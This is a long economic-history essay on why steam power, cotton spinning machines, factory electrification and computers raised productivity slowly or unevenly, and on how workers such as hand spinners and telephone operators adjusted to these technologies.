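To find out what steam did for the economy as a whole, Crafts used growth accounting, which divides growth in output per worker among its sources. Steam's contribution, in percentage points a year, is

contribution = s·k + w·a

Here s is the share of national income that owners earn from steam equipment, and k is the growth rate of that equipment per worker. In the second term, w is the share of steam-powered services in the economy's output, and a is the growth of total factor productivity in providing them. The first term measures the gain from giving workers more engines, and the second measures the gain from better engines.

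Between 1800 and 1830, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, but income from steam engines was only about 0.4% of national income. Multiplying the two shows that the added horsepower raised annual growth in output per worker by 0.016 percentage points. Better engines added only about 0.001 points more, because engines outside Cornwall hardly improved. Although visitors to Manchester could see engines at work all over the city, steam raised British output per worker by only roughly half a percent over the full thirty years.

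For stationary engines, Crafts estimated the second term from falling costs. After adjusting for inflation, a horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. A saving of £3.9 on each of the 9.66 million horsepower installed in 1910 comes to £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, that is about 0.05 percentage points a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total (percentage points a year) |
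|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam made its largest contribution about 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent, and more than half of that contribution came from railways. An invention can transform a few industries but barely change the national average if those industries are small. Steam engines made up only about 1.5% of Britain's capital in 1830.

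Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, takes Crafts's results as a reason not to expect immediate gains from AI, though he thinks AI will probably affect productivity sooner than earlier technologies did. A faster effect is possible under the formula. At 3.9% a year, the stock of engines per worker doubled every 18 years. If it had doubled every year, the same 0.4% share of income would have yielded about 0.3 percentage points immediately, and more as the share rose. Steam's effect took so long to appear because steam started small and grew slowly, but a new technology could start small and grow quickly.

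Crafts did not try to measure benefits that engine owners could not charge for, such as gains from factories clustering together or from regions specialising because transport was cheap. He argues that these benefits were negligible before 1850 and probably larger afterwards, so counting them would increase steam's estimated effect on the economy without moving it any earlier.

Bottomley's more basic objection to calculations of this kind is that steam often did work that water, wind or horses could not have done, whereas the calculations assume it only did the same work more cheaply. London's main sewage pumping stations needed more than 2,500 horsepower, while an above-average water wheel of the time gave about 40 and the city had few places to put one. Even the market town of Bury St Edmunds could not use the local river to raise its drinking water, and in 1859 it installed a steam engine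 of about 8 horsepower.

This objection applies most strongly to an older estimate by Nick von Tunzelmann, who calculated in 1978 that replacing all of Britain's steam engines in 1800 would have cost 0.2% of national income. Crafts's cost calculation compares newer steam engines with older ones, so it depends less on whether water could have done the work, but his figures still depend on Kanefsky's count. If we simply raise his estimate of the contribution from stationary engines by 60%, steam's total for 1850 to 1870 rises from 0.41 to about 0.48 percentage points. Bottomley's evidence makes steam look more valuable in the later nineteenth century, but it gives little reason to date steam's impact earlier.

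### How fast the whole economy grew

Steam's small early contribution fits later estimates that Britain's economy grew more slowly during the industrial revolution than once thought. Older estimates put total factor productivity growth at 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830. In the 1980s Crafts and the economist Knick Harley lowered the growth estimates, largely by giving cotton and other fast-growing industries less weight in the total. In the estimates Crafts uses, GDP grew by 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780, 1.7% from 1780 to 1831 and 2.4% from 1831 to 1873. Total factor productivity growth in the same periods was zero, 0.3% and 0.75% a year.

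The historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson argued in 1992 that these estimates, as national averages, hide the upheaval in regions such as Lancashire, and that the statistics measure the work of women and children poorly. In 1997 the economist Peter Temin also challenged them, pointing out that Britain went on exporting many manufactured goods besides cotton and iron, which would be odd if only a few industries had become more productive. Harley and Crafts replied that Britain had to import so much food that it might have exported those goods anyway.

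The case for slow national growth has held up fairly well, but Berg and Hudson's point limits what it can tell us, because a region or an occupation can change completely while the national average moves by a fraction of a percent. Slow growth is also consistent with an important role for technology. In a companion paper, *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (2004), Crafts concludes that technological change, including the new equipment that embodied it, accounted for the entire acceleration in labour productivity. Steam was a small part of that change in the early decades. Cotton textiles were a much larger part, accounting for about a quarter of British total factor productivity growth between 1780 and 1860.

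### The machines that replaced hand spinning

In 1760 a spinner at a wheel made one thread at a time. James Hargreaves's jenny, from the mid-1760s, spun many at once. So did Richard Arkwright's water-frame, patented in 1769, the same year as Watt's condenser. Samuel Crompton's mule followed in about 1779 and could make both the strong and the soft yarns that weavers needed.

*After the great inventions* (Maw, Solar and colleagues, 2022) collects estimates made at the time. England had about 350,000 spindles on cotton-spinning machines in 1784. Britain had 1.9 million in 1787 and 2.4 million in 1789, and the United Kingdom had 17.5 million by 1845. The early numbers are partly guesswork and cover different areas, so they may exaggerate the jump in the 1780s. New machines also displaced slightly older ones. Jennies carried over 80% of the spindles in 1784 but only 3% in 1811, when mules carried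 90%. The 90% figure comes from a survey by Crompton, the mule's inventor, who had a motive to overstate its success because he was asking Parliament for a reward, but other evidence also points to a rapid decline of the jenny.

Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that hand spinning employed about 700,000 people around 1770, 8% of the British population and nearly all of them women. He compared places that the writer Arthur Young visited in about 1770 with the same places in a government survey of the 1830s. People spun for a living in more than 40% of them at the time of Young's visits, but none reported it in the 1830s. Hand spinning of cotton disappeared first, followed by wool and flax. The new textile factories employed less than 1% of the population in 1851, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Machines therefore eliminated what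 was probably Britain's largest occupation outside farming within about sixty years, while steam had still not overtaken water power sixty years after Watt's patent.

Spinning machines had several advantages over the steam engine, including far larger savings. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) cites Robert Allen's estimate that even the first jennies tripled what a worker could spin. Schneider puts the increase in productivity between 1760 and 1830 at more than a hundredfold. The inflation-adjusted price of the finest yarn fell from 1,091 pence a pound in 1785 to 76 pence in 1800. Hand spinners could not compete with the machines for long, whereas a miller with a good water wheel could compete with steam for decades.

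Britain also already had most of what the machines required. A jenny worked by hand and fitted into a cottage, and Arkwright reckoned in 1784 that two thirds of them were in workers' homes. Larger machines ran on water power, which millwrights had used for centuries, and by the mid-1790s Britain had some 360 water-powered mills of Arkwright's type. Spinning wheels were cheap, so there was little investment in old equipment to protect. The inventors of cotton machinery had to solve only one problem, which was much the same in every cottage and mill, whereas steam engineers had to solve a new one for each use during the long progression from mine pumps to ocean steamers. A general-purpose technology may therefore spread more slowly than a machine for a single task because it has so many uses.

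Maw and colleagues collected 1,465 newspaper advertisements for the sale of cotton machinery between 1780 and 1835, covering more than 20,000 machines. Over that period, spinning mules in particular grew much larger, and machines became faster and needed fewer workers. The researchers conclude that these small improvements raised productivity more than the original switch from hand spinning to machines did.

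### French mills and the problem of layout

Mill owners could buy spinning machines before they learned how to run a factory full of them. Juhász and colleagues studied this in France, where workshops built the machines from British designs. They compared surveys of cotton mills in 1806 and around 1840 with surveys of ironworks and paper mills from similar dates. All three industries adopted new techniques in those decades, but ironworks and paper mills had operated as centralised plants for centuries. Cotton spinning was just moving from homes into mills, and nobody had a standard plan for the buildings.

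A mill had to pass cotton from one machine to the next without interruption and carry power to every floor. The walls had to withstand the vibration, and the rooms had to be light enough to work in without too great a risk of fire. Owners also had to work out how to pay their workers. Home spinners had been paid by the piece, but in a mill the whole line set the pace, so an owner could not easily tell who had produced what. Few owners had relevant experience. In a sample of 148 early French spinning businesses, nearly two thirds of the owners came from trade, banking or other commercial work.

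In 1806 the productivity of the cotton mills varied enormously, and many mills performed very poorly. By 1840 productivity had risen by 82%, or about 1.8% a year, long after the mills had adopted the machines. Most of the gain came from the bottom of the range, as inefficient mills closed and better ones opened. Productivity also rose by 68% in ironworks and 33% in paper mills, but in those industries good and bad plants improved alike.

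The difference might have other causes, such as the Napoleonic Wars, which disrupted the cotton trade more in some regions than in others. The pattern remains when the researchers compare mills within the same region, but they compare cotton with only two other industries. The mill buildings provide more direct evidence. Early mills varied almost at random in their number of floors and how square they were, and later ones converged on similar designs. Newer mills were also more productive in 1806 than older ones, even after the researchers allowed for newer machinery. If the difficulty had been learning to operate the machines, the older mills should have been more productive, given their longer experience.

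Mills near a highly productive one also did better, but only in the early period, while good designs were still spreading. British engineers could have taught the French a good deal, but Britain restricted the emigration of skilled workers, and British industry began publishing manuals of good practice only in the 1830s. Until then, many owners discovered that their layout was bad only after they had built the mill. Few of them caught up, and newcomers built most of the better mills.

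## Why productivity came late with electric factories and computers

A century after the French cotton mills, American manufacturers had to solve their own layout problem when electric motors replaced steam engines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces the change through the engineering journals of the time. Between about 1880 and 1930, manufacturers drove their machines in four ways, and most of the gains came only with the last, in which every machine had its own motor.

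### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of the early 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned metal "line shafts" that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. Other belts ran to the next floor through holes in the ceiling, through which fire could also spread. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and engineers estimated that turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. Work stopped throughout a room when a shaft broke, and throughout the factory when the engine did.

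Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883, and reliable motors of more than one horsepower followed in 1885. Most early users put a motor where the steam engine had been and left the building and the order of the work unchanged, so the switch caused little disruption. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, two motors in the basement turned the old shafts and together drove 1,700 looms, with power from a dam upriver. One shoe factory in Maine kept this kind of arrangement until 1962. Switching saved money for mills that could draw on distant water power and for small workshops, since small steam engines burned a lot of coal for the power they gave. For most large factories, a big steam engine was still cheaper.

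In the early 1890s some manufacturers began dividing their machines into groups, each with a motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors for some 40 shops. This "group drive" let a manager shut down one department or run it alone at night, and a broken shaft stopped only that department. Group drive typically used 20 to 25% less coal than a steam engine with line shafts. But fuel made up at most about 3% of the cost of the product, so the saving came to less than 1% of total costs.

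The effect on buildings mattered more. The short shafts could point in any direction, and in 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main building. Belts could hardly have reached those wings. Walls no longer needed holes for belts, so owners could separate departments with fireproof walls, and many paid lower insurance premiums. Some owners were willing to pay extra for group drive. In 1893 a textile mill in South Carolina chose it although it was the most expensive proposal.

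Most engineers of the 1890s advised against going further to "unit drive", in which each machine has its own motor. The machines in a group rarely all work at full load together, so a shared motor only has to cover their average load plus a margin, while a machine's own motor has to cover its peak load. Unit drive therefore often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity, and it usually cost somewhat more to install, even though the roof no longer had to carry heavy shafts. It saved energy and maintenance, but driving the machinery accounted for less than a tenth of production costs, probably nearer a twentieth.

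Unit drive was worth having because it let a machine stand anywhere. Manufacturers could arrange machines in the order they were used, so workers spent less time moving material. Overhead cranes could reach every part of the floor, and skylights and lamps could go where the belts had been. Machines ran at steadier speeds, and a growing firm could add a building without rehanging its shafts. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

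These reports came from enthusiasts at engineers' meetings, but they show that the main advantages were public knowledge by 1901, so ignorance can't explain much of the delay that followed. Unit drive became the usual method only in the 1920s, and in 1926 a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many purposes.

### Why factory owners waited

Electric motors were slow to raise productivity partly because other factory equipment was not ready for them. Toolmakers designed their machines for belts and pulleys, and even in 1904 several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted only 30% of their models to take a motor. The cheapest and simplest motors ran on alternating current, but their speed was hard to vary. This mattered less as factories bought more specialised machines, which did the same job at much the same speed all day.

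Cheap electricity also came late. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in American factories still ran on power that the factories generated themselves. Over the next decade, utilities built large stations with steam turbines and connected them into regional networks. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that electricity prices fell substantially in real terms between 1914 and 1917. By 1919, purchased electricity ran 57% of motor capacity. Customers also needed advice, because a motor did not raise output by itself. From 1905, the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and sent engineers to install them free of charge.

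David and Wright attribute the delay mainly to old factories that were still in good enough condition to be worth running. Suppose an old plant spends 90 cents on labour, fuel and materials for each dollar of sales. A new electric plant would spend only 75 cents, but its building and equipment would cost another 20 cents a year for each dollar of sales, for a total of 95 cents. The owner of the old plant does better to keep it, because the money spent building it is gone either way. A new firm, which has to build a plant anyway, will choose the electric design. New methods therefore spread only as fast as firms build new plants, even if everyone understands the methods well. An investment boom like that of the 1920s speeds up their spread.

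### The surge of the 1920s

The table shows what share of the power driving factory machinery was electric, along with two measures of productivity that Devine took from the economist John Kendrick. The productivity figures are converted here so that 1899 equals 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of drive capacity | Output per hour of labour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
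| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

For twenty years, electric motors spread while labour productivity rose slowly and capital productivity fell. Then both rose sharply within a decade. Capital productivity was already falling before 1899, so motors did not start the decline, but they may have added to it. Under group drive, manufacturers often installed motors in addition to their existing equipment, so they paid for two systems at once.

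The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. In a longer version, *Computer and Dynamo*, he remarked that people in 1900 might have seen dynamos, or generators, "everywhere but in the economic statistics". Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s. According to David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), electric motors still made up well under half of one percent of power capacity in manufacturing at the end of that decade. Their share passed one half only around 1920, some forty years after Edison's stations opened.

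David also compared industries and found that total factor productivity growth sped up most in the 1920s where the capacity of motors on the factory floor had grown most. In the 1990 article, he attributed about half of the acceleration in manufacturing to these motors. He had to use motor capacity as a stand-in for unit drive because nobody had collected figures on how factories distributed their power.

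The pattern of adoption helps explain why the surge came after the halfway mark. A factory raises the industry's average productivity in the year it electrifies, then only keeps the average at that higher level. Productivity growth is therefore fastest when the most factories are switching, which happens at about 50% adoption on an S-shaped curve. David showed algebraically that the peak comes slightly later, because the same saving is a larger percentage of costs that have already fallen.

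### How much of the surge came from electricity

According to David and Wright, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of industries, so they argue that the cause must have affected nearly all factories. The capital needed per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 groups during the 1920s, after rising in all 17 between 1899 and 1909. It fell most in the industries that had electrified most.

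David and Wright also credit a change in the labour market. In the decade before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year arrived in the United States. The First World War and then new laws ended this, and after 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70% more in real terms than ten years earlier. Employers chose workers more carefully and kept them longer, which suited electrified plants, where one unreliable worker could hold up a whole line. Henry Ford's assembly methods were also spreading, and they worked better when wires rather than shafts carried power to the machines.

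Manufacturing's total factor productivity rose by 76% over the decade, and Crocker's figures suggest that electricity cannot account for all of that increase. If every factory had switched to unit drive in those ten years and gained 30%, that would explain less than half of it. Plants designed for electricity from the start may have gained more than the converted ones Crocker heard about, but David's estimate of about half looks reasonable.

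Britain offers a partial test. Before the First World War, its manufacturing productivity had grown about as slowly as America's. Between 1924 and 1937 it grew by 1.9% a year, up from 0.6%, and the capital needed per unit of output fell in every group of industries. Productivity also grew faster after 1929 than before, which fits the timing of the national grid, mostly built between 1929 and 1933. Yet the British acceleration was less than a third of the American one, although real labour costs had risen about as much. David and Wright suspect that American firms had more experience in saving labour and could hire high-school graduates who learned new routines quickly. In Britain, apprenticeships were declining and nothing had replaced them.

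In *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou doubt that electricity generally brings a productivity surge. They measured electricity use per manufacturing worker in five countries and found that by the mid-1930s Britain, France, Germany and Japan had only reached the American level of 1920. David and Wright had written that British factories were about as electrified as American ones by the end of the decade. Both can be right, because two countries can run the same share of their machinery on electricity but use different amounts per worker. British manufacturers paid roughly 50% more for each unit of electricity than American ones, so they had reason to use less.

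Ristuccia and Solomou did not find the American link between electrification and lasting productivity gains in every other country they studied. Across 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935, the link was moderate at best. Those five years included a slump and a recovery, which could easily hide the effect of new machinery, and low electricity consumption could explain why Britain gained less. Their results are stronger evidence against the idea that a general-purpose technology guarantees a productivity surge than against the claim that electricity contributed to the American one.

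Other recent studies cast doubt on earlier accounts of where the delay arose. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) studied American industries county by county from 1890 to 1940. It compared industries that had needed a lot of energy before electrification with industries that had needed little, in counties near early hydroelectric plants and in counties far from them. Labour productivity rose soon after electricity arrived and stayed higher, and firms were quick to invest and reorganise. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) found that North Carolina factories that electrified between 1905 and 1926 increased their output and productivity relative to those that did not. Better-run factories may have electrified first, which could explain part of Damron's result, but this is less of a problem for the county study because its comparison is based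 on distance from hydroelectric plants.

Productivity gains can come late because an industry waits decades to adopt a technology, even if it then benefits quickly, or because it adopts the technology early but takes decades to learn how to use it. National statistics look much the same in both cases. The new studies suggest that late adoption accounted for more of electricity's delay than the usual story allows, and Damron connects it to the state of transmission lines and financial markets. This makes electricity a more encouraging precedent for anyone hoping for quick gains from a technology that is easy to obtain. The French cotton industry is a less encouraging precedent, because it had the machines for decades before most mills ran well.

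### Computers and the Solow paradox

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This combination of rapid progress in computing and slow productivity growth became known as the Solow paradox. David and Moses Abramovitz estimated that American total factor productivity grew by 1.45% a year from 1929 to 1966 but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. Economists offered three main explanations: the gains were missing from the statistics, computers did not matter much, or the gains had yet to come.

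Statisticians calculate real output by dividing the value of sales by a price index. If the index overstates inflation or misses an improvement in quality, measured productivity grows too slowly. An official commission concluded in the 1990s that the consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. Such errors can explain the slowdown in productivity growth after 1966 only if they got worse, because a constant error would lower growth equally in both periods. Even when David added the full 1.1 points to growth after 1966 and nothing to growth before, a very generous assumption, about 0.3 points of the slowdown remained.

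One reason official statistics might have understated productivity growth is that services such as finance and trade, where output is hard to define, were taking up more of the economy. The economist Zvi Griliches found that this shift explained less than 12% of the slowdown in labour productivity. David found a more promising explanation in the growing number of new products, which computers had made cheaper to design and distribute. New products usually fall in price fastest in their first years, and statisticians tended to add them to the price index only after that. By David's rough estimate, new products rose from about 9% of what an American supermarket stocked in the mid-1970s to 46% in 1992.

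Manufacturing, where output is easier to count than in services, gives some support to the idea of hidden gains. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that labour productivity grew by 5.7% a year from 1990 to 1996 in the manufacturing industries that used computers heavily and by 2.6% in the others, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Most computers were in services, where similar gains could have gone unrecorded.

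Daniel Sichel argued in 1997 that computers were too small a part of the economy to raise growth much. Between 1987 and 1993 the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17% a year and earned about 0.9% of national income, while software grew by about 15% and earned 0.7%. Sichel used the same kind of calculation that Crafts used for steam, multiplying each growth rate by its income share and adding the results, which gives about 0.26 percentage points of growth a year. This explains well why there was no computer boom, but, as David objected, it doesn't explain why productivity growth from all other sources had collapsed.

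David himself favoured delay as the explanation. Computers provided 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990, so in the late 1980s they had spread through the economy about as far as electricity had spread through factories around 1900. Many offices also kept their mainframes when they bought personal computers, and often used the personal computers as little more than terminals for the mainframes. Documents looked better, but offices hardly changed how they organised their work. David compared this with group drive, in which manufacturers added electric motors but kept the shafts.

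David was cautious about comparing computers with electric motors. The share of motors on the factory floor had grown by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, and he estimated that the computer share grew by 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997, but he thought the close match was probably a coincidence. In his view, the history of electricity showed only that 1990 was too early to be disappointed in computers, and nobody could use it to predict whether or when productivity would surge.

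Productivity growth did eventually surge, but only for about a decade. Output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.5% a year from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, and 1.3% a year over the following decade, according to figures published in 2017 by the economist Chad Syverson. Stephen Oliner and Sichel, who had earlier thought the stock of computers too small to matter, attributed about two thirds of the acceleration in the late 1990s to making and using information technology. Sichel's two results are compatible because the stock of computers had grown much larger by then.

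The computer surge lasted only about ten years, which fits poorly with the comparison to electricity. David and Wright see the 1920s as the start of a period of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. Mismeasurement does not explain the slowdown after the computer surge well. Syverson found that productivity slowed in many rich countries at about the same time, and that the slowdown was no larger in countries that made or used more information technology.

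### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson combined the delay and the measurement problem in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When a firm buys a machine, the statistics record it as part of the economy's output and then as part of the firm's capital. When the firm's staff spend a year redesigning how they work, retraining each other and tidying up records, the statistics record their wages and hours but usually not the valuable thing they have built, known as intangible capital. The firm's measured productivity therefore dips. When the redesign starts to pay off, output rises with no recorded investment to account for it, so productivity seems to grow faster than it really does. A graph of measured productivity falls a little and then climbs, roughly like the letter J.

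A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. For two years it puts 10% of its effort into a redesign. Everyone then returns to production, and the firm makes 5 extra units a year.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers on the redesign | Recorded output | Output including the redesign | Change in measured productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 | −10% |
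| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 0% |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 105 | 105 | +16.7% |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 105 | 105 | 0% |

The statistics show a sharp fall and then a boom. If we value the redesign at what the workers could have made instead, the firm invested 20 units and earns 5 a year on them, a return of 25%. That may be just a fair return on a redesign that will be out of date in a few years. If so, the firm's true total factor productivity never changed, and both the fall and the boom appear because the accounts leave out the investment.

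For a whole economy the formula is, in simplified form,

measured growth ≈ true growth + c·u − n·v

where both growth rates refer to total factor productivity. Here n is uncounted investment as a share of output, and v is how much faster that investment grows than ordinary capital. In the other term, c is the share of income that the uncounted capital earns, and u is how much faster its stock grows than ordinary capital. Suppose that firms put 2% of output into redesign and that this effort grows 25 percentage points a year faster than ordinary capital. If the stock they have built is still negligible, measured growth comes out 0.5 points too low. Some years later the effort may be growing only as fast as ordinary capital, while the accumulated stock earns 5% of income and grows 10 points faster. Measured growth is then 0.5 points too high.

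Even a large redesign effort therefore lowers measured growth only while it grows faster than the rest of the economy, which limits how much growth a J-curve can hide. If none of the redesign has paid off yet, uncounted investment would have to rise from nothing to about 10% of output to hide one percentage point of growth a year for ten years.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the hidden investment from share prices. If investors value firms far above the cost of their equipment and software, and the gap is larger in firms with more software, the researchers treat it as a sign of intangible capital that came with the software. They calculated that American total factor productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than in the official figures, mostly because of software. Share prices also reflect market power and investor optimism, either of which would make the hidden capital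 look larger than it is.

### Telling a J-curve from a technology that does little

A technology on the early part of a J-curve can produce the same national statistics for years as one that achieves nothing. Supporters of a disappointing technology can always say that the gains are still to come, and they can cite the forty years between Edison's power stations and the productivity gains of the 1920s. Their claim becomes testable if they say in advance how much firms are spending on reorganisation and when that spending should raise productivity.

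Surveys should be able to measure some of that spending even if the national accounts leave it out, because firms know roughly how many hours their staff spend on training and on setting up new systems. If the hours are few, or have stopped growing, any hidden investment is too small to hold measured growth down. High spending is weaker evidence of hidden investment, since firms can also waste money on a redesign, as some of the French mill owners did on their buildings.

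The better evidence comes from following the same firms for several years. Under a J-curve, firms that reorganise around a technology should at first do no better than others, or even worse, and then pull ahead. Firms that only buy the equipment should gain little. If the technology does little, neither group should pull ahead. In a 2003 study of 527 large American firms, Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found a delayed gain like the one a J-curve predicts. Computers contributed about as much to productivity as an ordinary investment would when measured over one year, and up to five times as much over five to seven years. Successful firms may also have bought more computers because they were doing well, so the study is not conclusive, but a useless technology would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

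A few firms can also make large gains long before national productivity figures rise. When Crocker collected his reports in 1901, electric motors supplied perhaps 7% of the power in American factories, and productivity would not surge for almost twenty years. But some manufacturers had already rebuilt their shops around the motor and could report how much their output had increased.

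## How workers and generations adjust to new technology

Manufacturers who rebuilt their shops around the electric motor also needed people who could work in them. Existing workers can often learn a new skill or move to a growing occupation within a few years. If they don't, adjustment depends on cohort replacement, in which young people learn the skill before they start work and gradually replace retiring workers.

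Cohort replacement is slow even if every young person learns the skill. Suppose that careers last 40 years, that workers are spread evenly across all ages, and that only new entrants learn. One fortieth of the workforce retires each year and entrants with the skill replace them, so the share who have it after t years is t/40. That is a quarter after 10 years and half after 20. Retraining speeds this up a great deal. If 5% of the existing workers who still lack the skill learn it each year, the share becomes

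1 − (1 − t/40) · 0.95^t

where 1 − t/40 is the part of the original workforce still at work, and 0.95^t is the fraction of those people who have not yet learned.

| Years since the skill appeared | Share with the skill, only entrants learn | Share with the skill, 5% of the others also learn each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 32% |
| 10 | 25% | 55% |
| 20 | 50% | 82% |
| 30 | 75% | 95% |

With this modest amount of retraining, half the workforce has the skill after about nine years instead of 20. The pace therefore depends heavily on how many mid-career workers retrain, and this has varied greatly from one technology to another.

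### Why older workers moved into factories but not into computing

In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) used US census records of men aged 16 to 64 to track occupations over two periods of about 40 years. The first started in 1900, when electricity and the assembly line were beginning to change manufacturing, and the second in 1980, when computers and communications technology were spreading.

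They first measured how exposed each occupation was to the new technology. An occupation's exposure is

sum over all industries of (share of the occupation's workers in the industry) × (the industry's use of the technology)

For 1900, they treated manufacturing industries as using the technology and all others as not using it, so an occupation's exposure was the share of its workers in manufacturing. Machinists and toolmakers were among the most exposed. For 1980, they measured an industry's use by the share of its costs spent on information and communications technology, and the most exposed occupations included scientists, managers and instructors. They then estimated how much faster employment grew in an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than average.

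| | Manufacturing, 1900–1940 | Computers and communications, 1980–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra employment growth in the more exposed occupation | about 20% | about 10% |
| When employment responded | by 1920 | after 2000 |
| Response of men aged 16–29 compared with men aged 30–64 | 21% larger | 124% larger |
| Relative pay | little change | rose quickly in the 1980s, later fell back |

Older men moved into the growing manufacturing occupations almost as readily as younger men did. But their response to growth in computer-intensive occupations was statistically indistinguishable from zero in every decade, and younger workers accounted for nearly all of that growth. Data from 17 developed countries show the same recent shift towards younger workers.

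Pay in computer-intensive occupations rose about two decades before employment did, which suggests that employers wanted these workers in the 1980s and could not get enough of them. If computers had simply taken a long time to become useful, pay and employment would both have risen slowly.

Adão and colleagues attribute the shortage to skill specificity, which is how much the skills a new technology rewards differ from those existing workers have. They scored each occupation by how much manual, routine and cognitive work it involved and calculated the distance between occupations. In 1900, the jobs that manufacturing created were about as close to other jobs as any. A farm labourer who moved to a factory had to change towns, but he still did manual work. In 1980, the computer-intensive jobs were unusually far from the rest. Among occupations exposed to computers, the more distant ones had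 weaker employment growth and stronger pay growth, as one would expect if outsiders had trouble entering them.

A model connects these findings. In simplified form, when a technology raises demand for certain jobs, the number of workers a generation supplies to them rises by

h · (increase in relative pay today) + g · (increase in lifetime relative pay expected at the start of a career)

Workers who started before the technology arrived have already chosen their skills. If the new jobs require very different skills, few of these workers move into them. Pay in the new jobs then stays high for longer, which attracts even more young people. The young may look unusually keen on a new technology partly because few older workers can move into the jobs it creates.

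The researchers set g at 0.4, based on an experiment with students choosing their college subjects, and set the average remaining career at 36 years. With h at zero, the model closely reproduces the computer episode, and raising h alone to an extremely large value reproduces the manufacturing one. When h is zero, the generations already at work can expect to miss about half of the total adjustment in their lifetimes. If h were 3, they would miss about a quarter, and the welfare lost to the slow transition would be a third smaller.

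Adão and colleagues derived the two values of h from the behavior of older workers, so the good fit for those workers is not an independent test. They also acknowledge that they have not shown that differences in tasks explain the whole gap between the episodes. They had to rate the occupations of 1900 with scores from the late twentieth century, and their analysis leaves out women. Still, the rival explanations fit the evidence less well. If young people in 1900 had merely found it easier to acquire skills, for instance, older workers would not have moved so readily. An earlier version of the paper, *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations*, found that training also responded strongly among the young and weakly among the old.

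In the model, the whole transition sped up when some older workers could choose their skills again after the technology arrived. Real retraining programmes may or may not achieve this, but the result means that a slow generational handover is not a fixed property of a technology.

### The telephone operators

Automatic telephone switching reduced the demand for telephone operators, whereas electricity and computers raised the demand for workers in the occupations that Adão and colleagues studied. In the early twentieth century, operators, nearly all of them young women, connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Inventors had built mechanical switches in the 1880s, but AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, began to install them widely only in the late 1910s, according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021). By then the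 number of possible connections in large cities had grown into the billions, and connecting calls by hand was becoming very expensive.

Cities switched to dial telephones one at a time, often overnight. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got them in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not until March 1939. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used such differences in timing to separate the effects of automation from other changes affecting working women. They studied 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. They matched census records to family trees on a genealogy website to follow individual women from one census to the next, even those who had married and changed their names.

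After a city switched to dial telephones, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80%. This removed about 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group that supplied most operators. Because turnover was high, the loss of these jobs may have closed off a first job to as many as 10 to 15% of the women in some cohorts.

The women who already had these jobs suffered most. Ten years later, they were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than women who had held the same job in cities that had not switched, a drop of roughly a third. Those over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all. The women who still worked had moved into occupations that typically paid around 5% less than those they would otherwise have had. A government survey of 78 displaced operators at the time found a similar pattern. A year after losing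 their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 worked elsewhere, many of them for less money.

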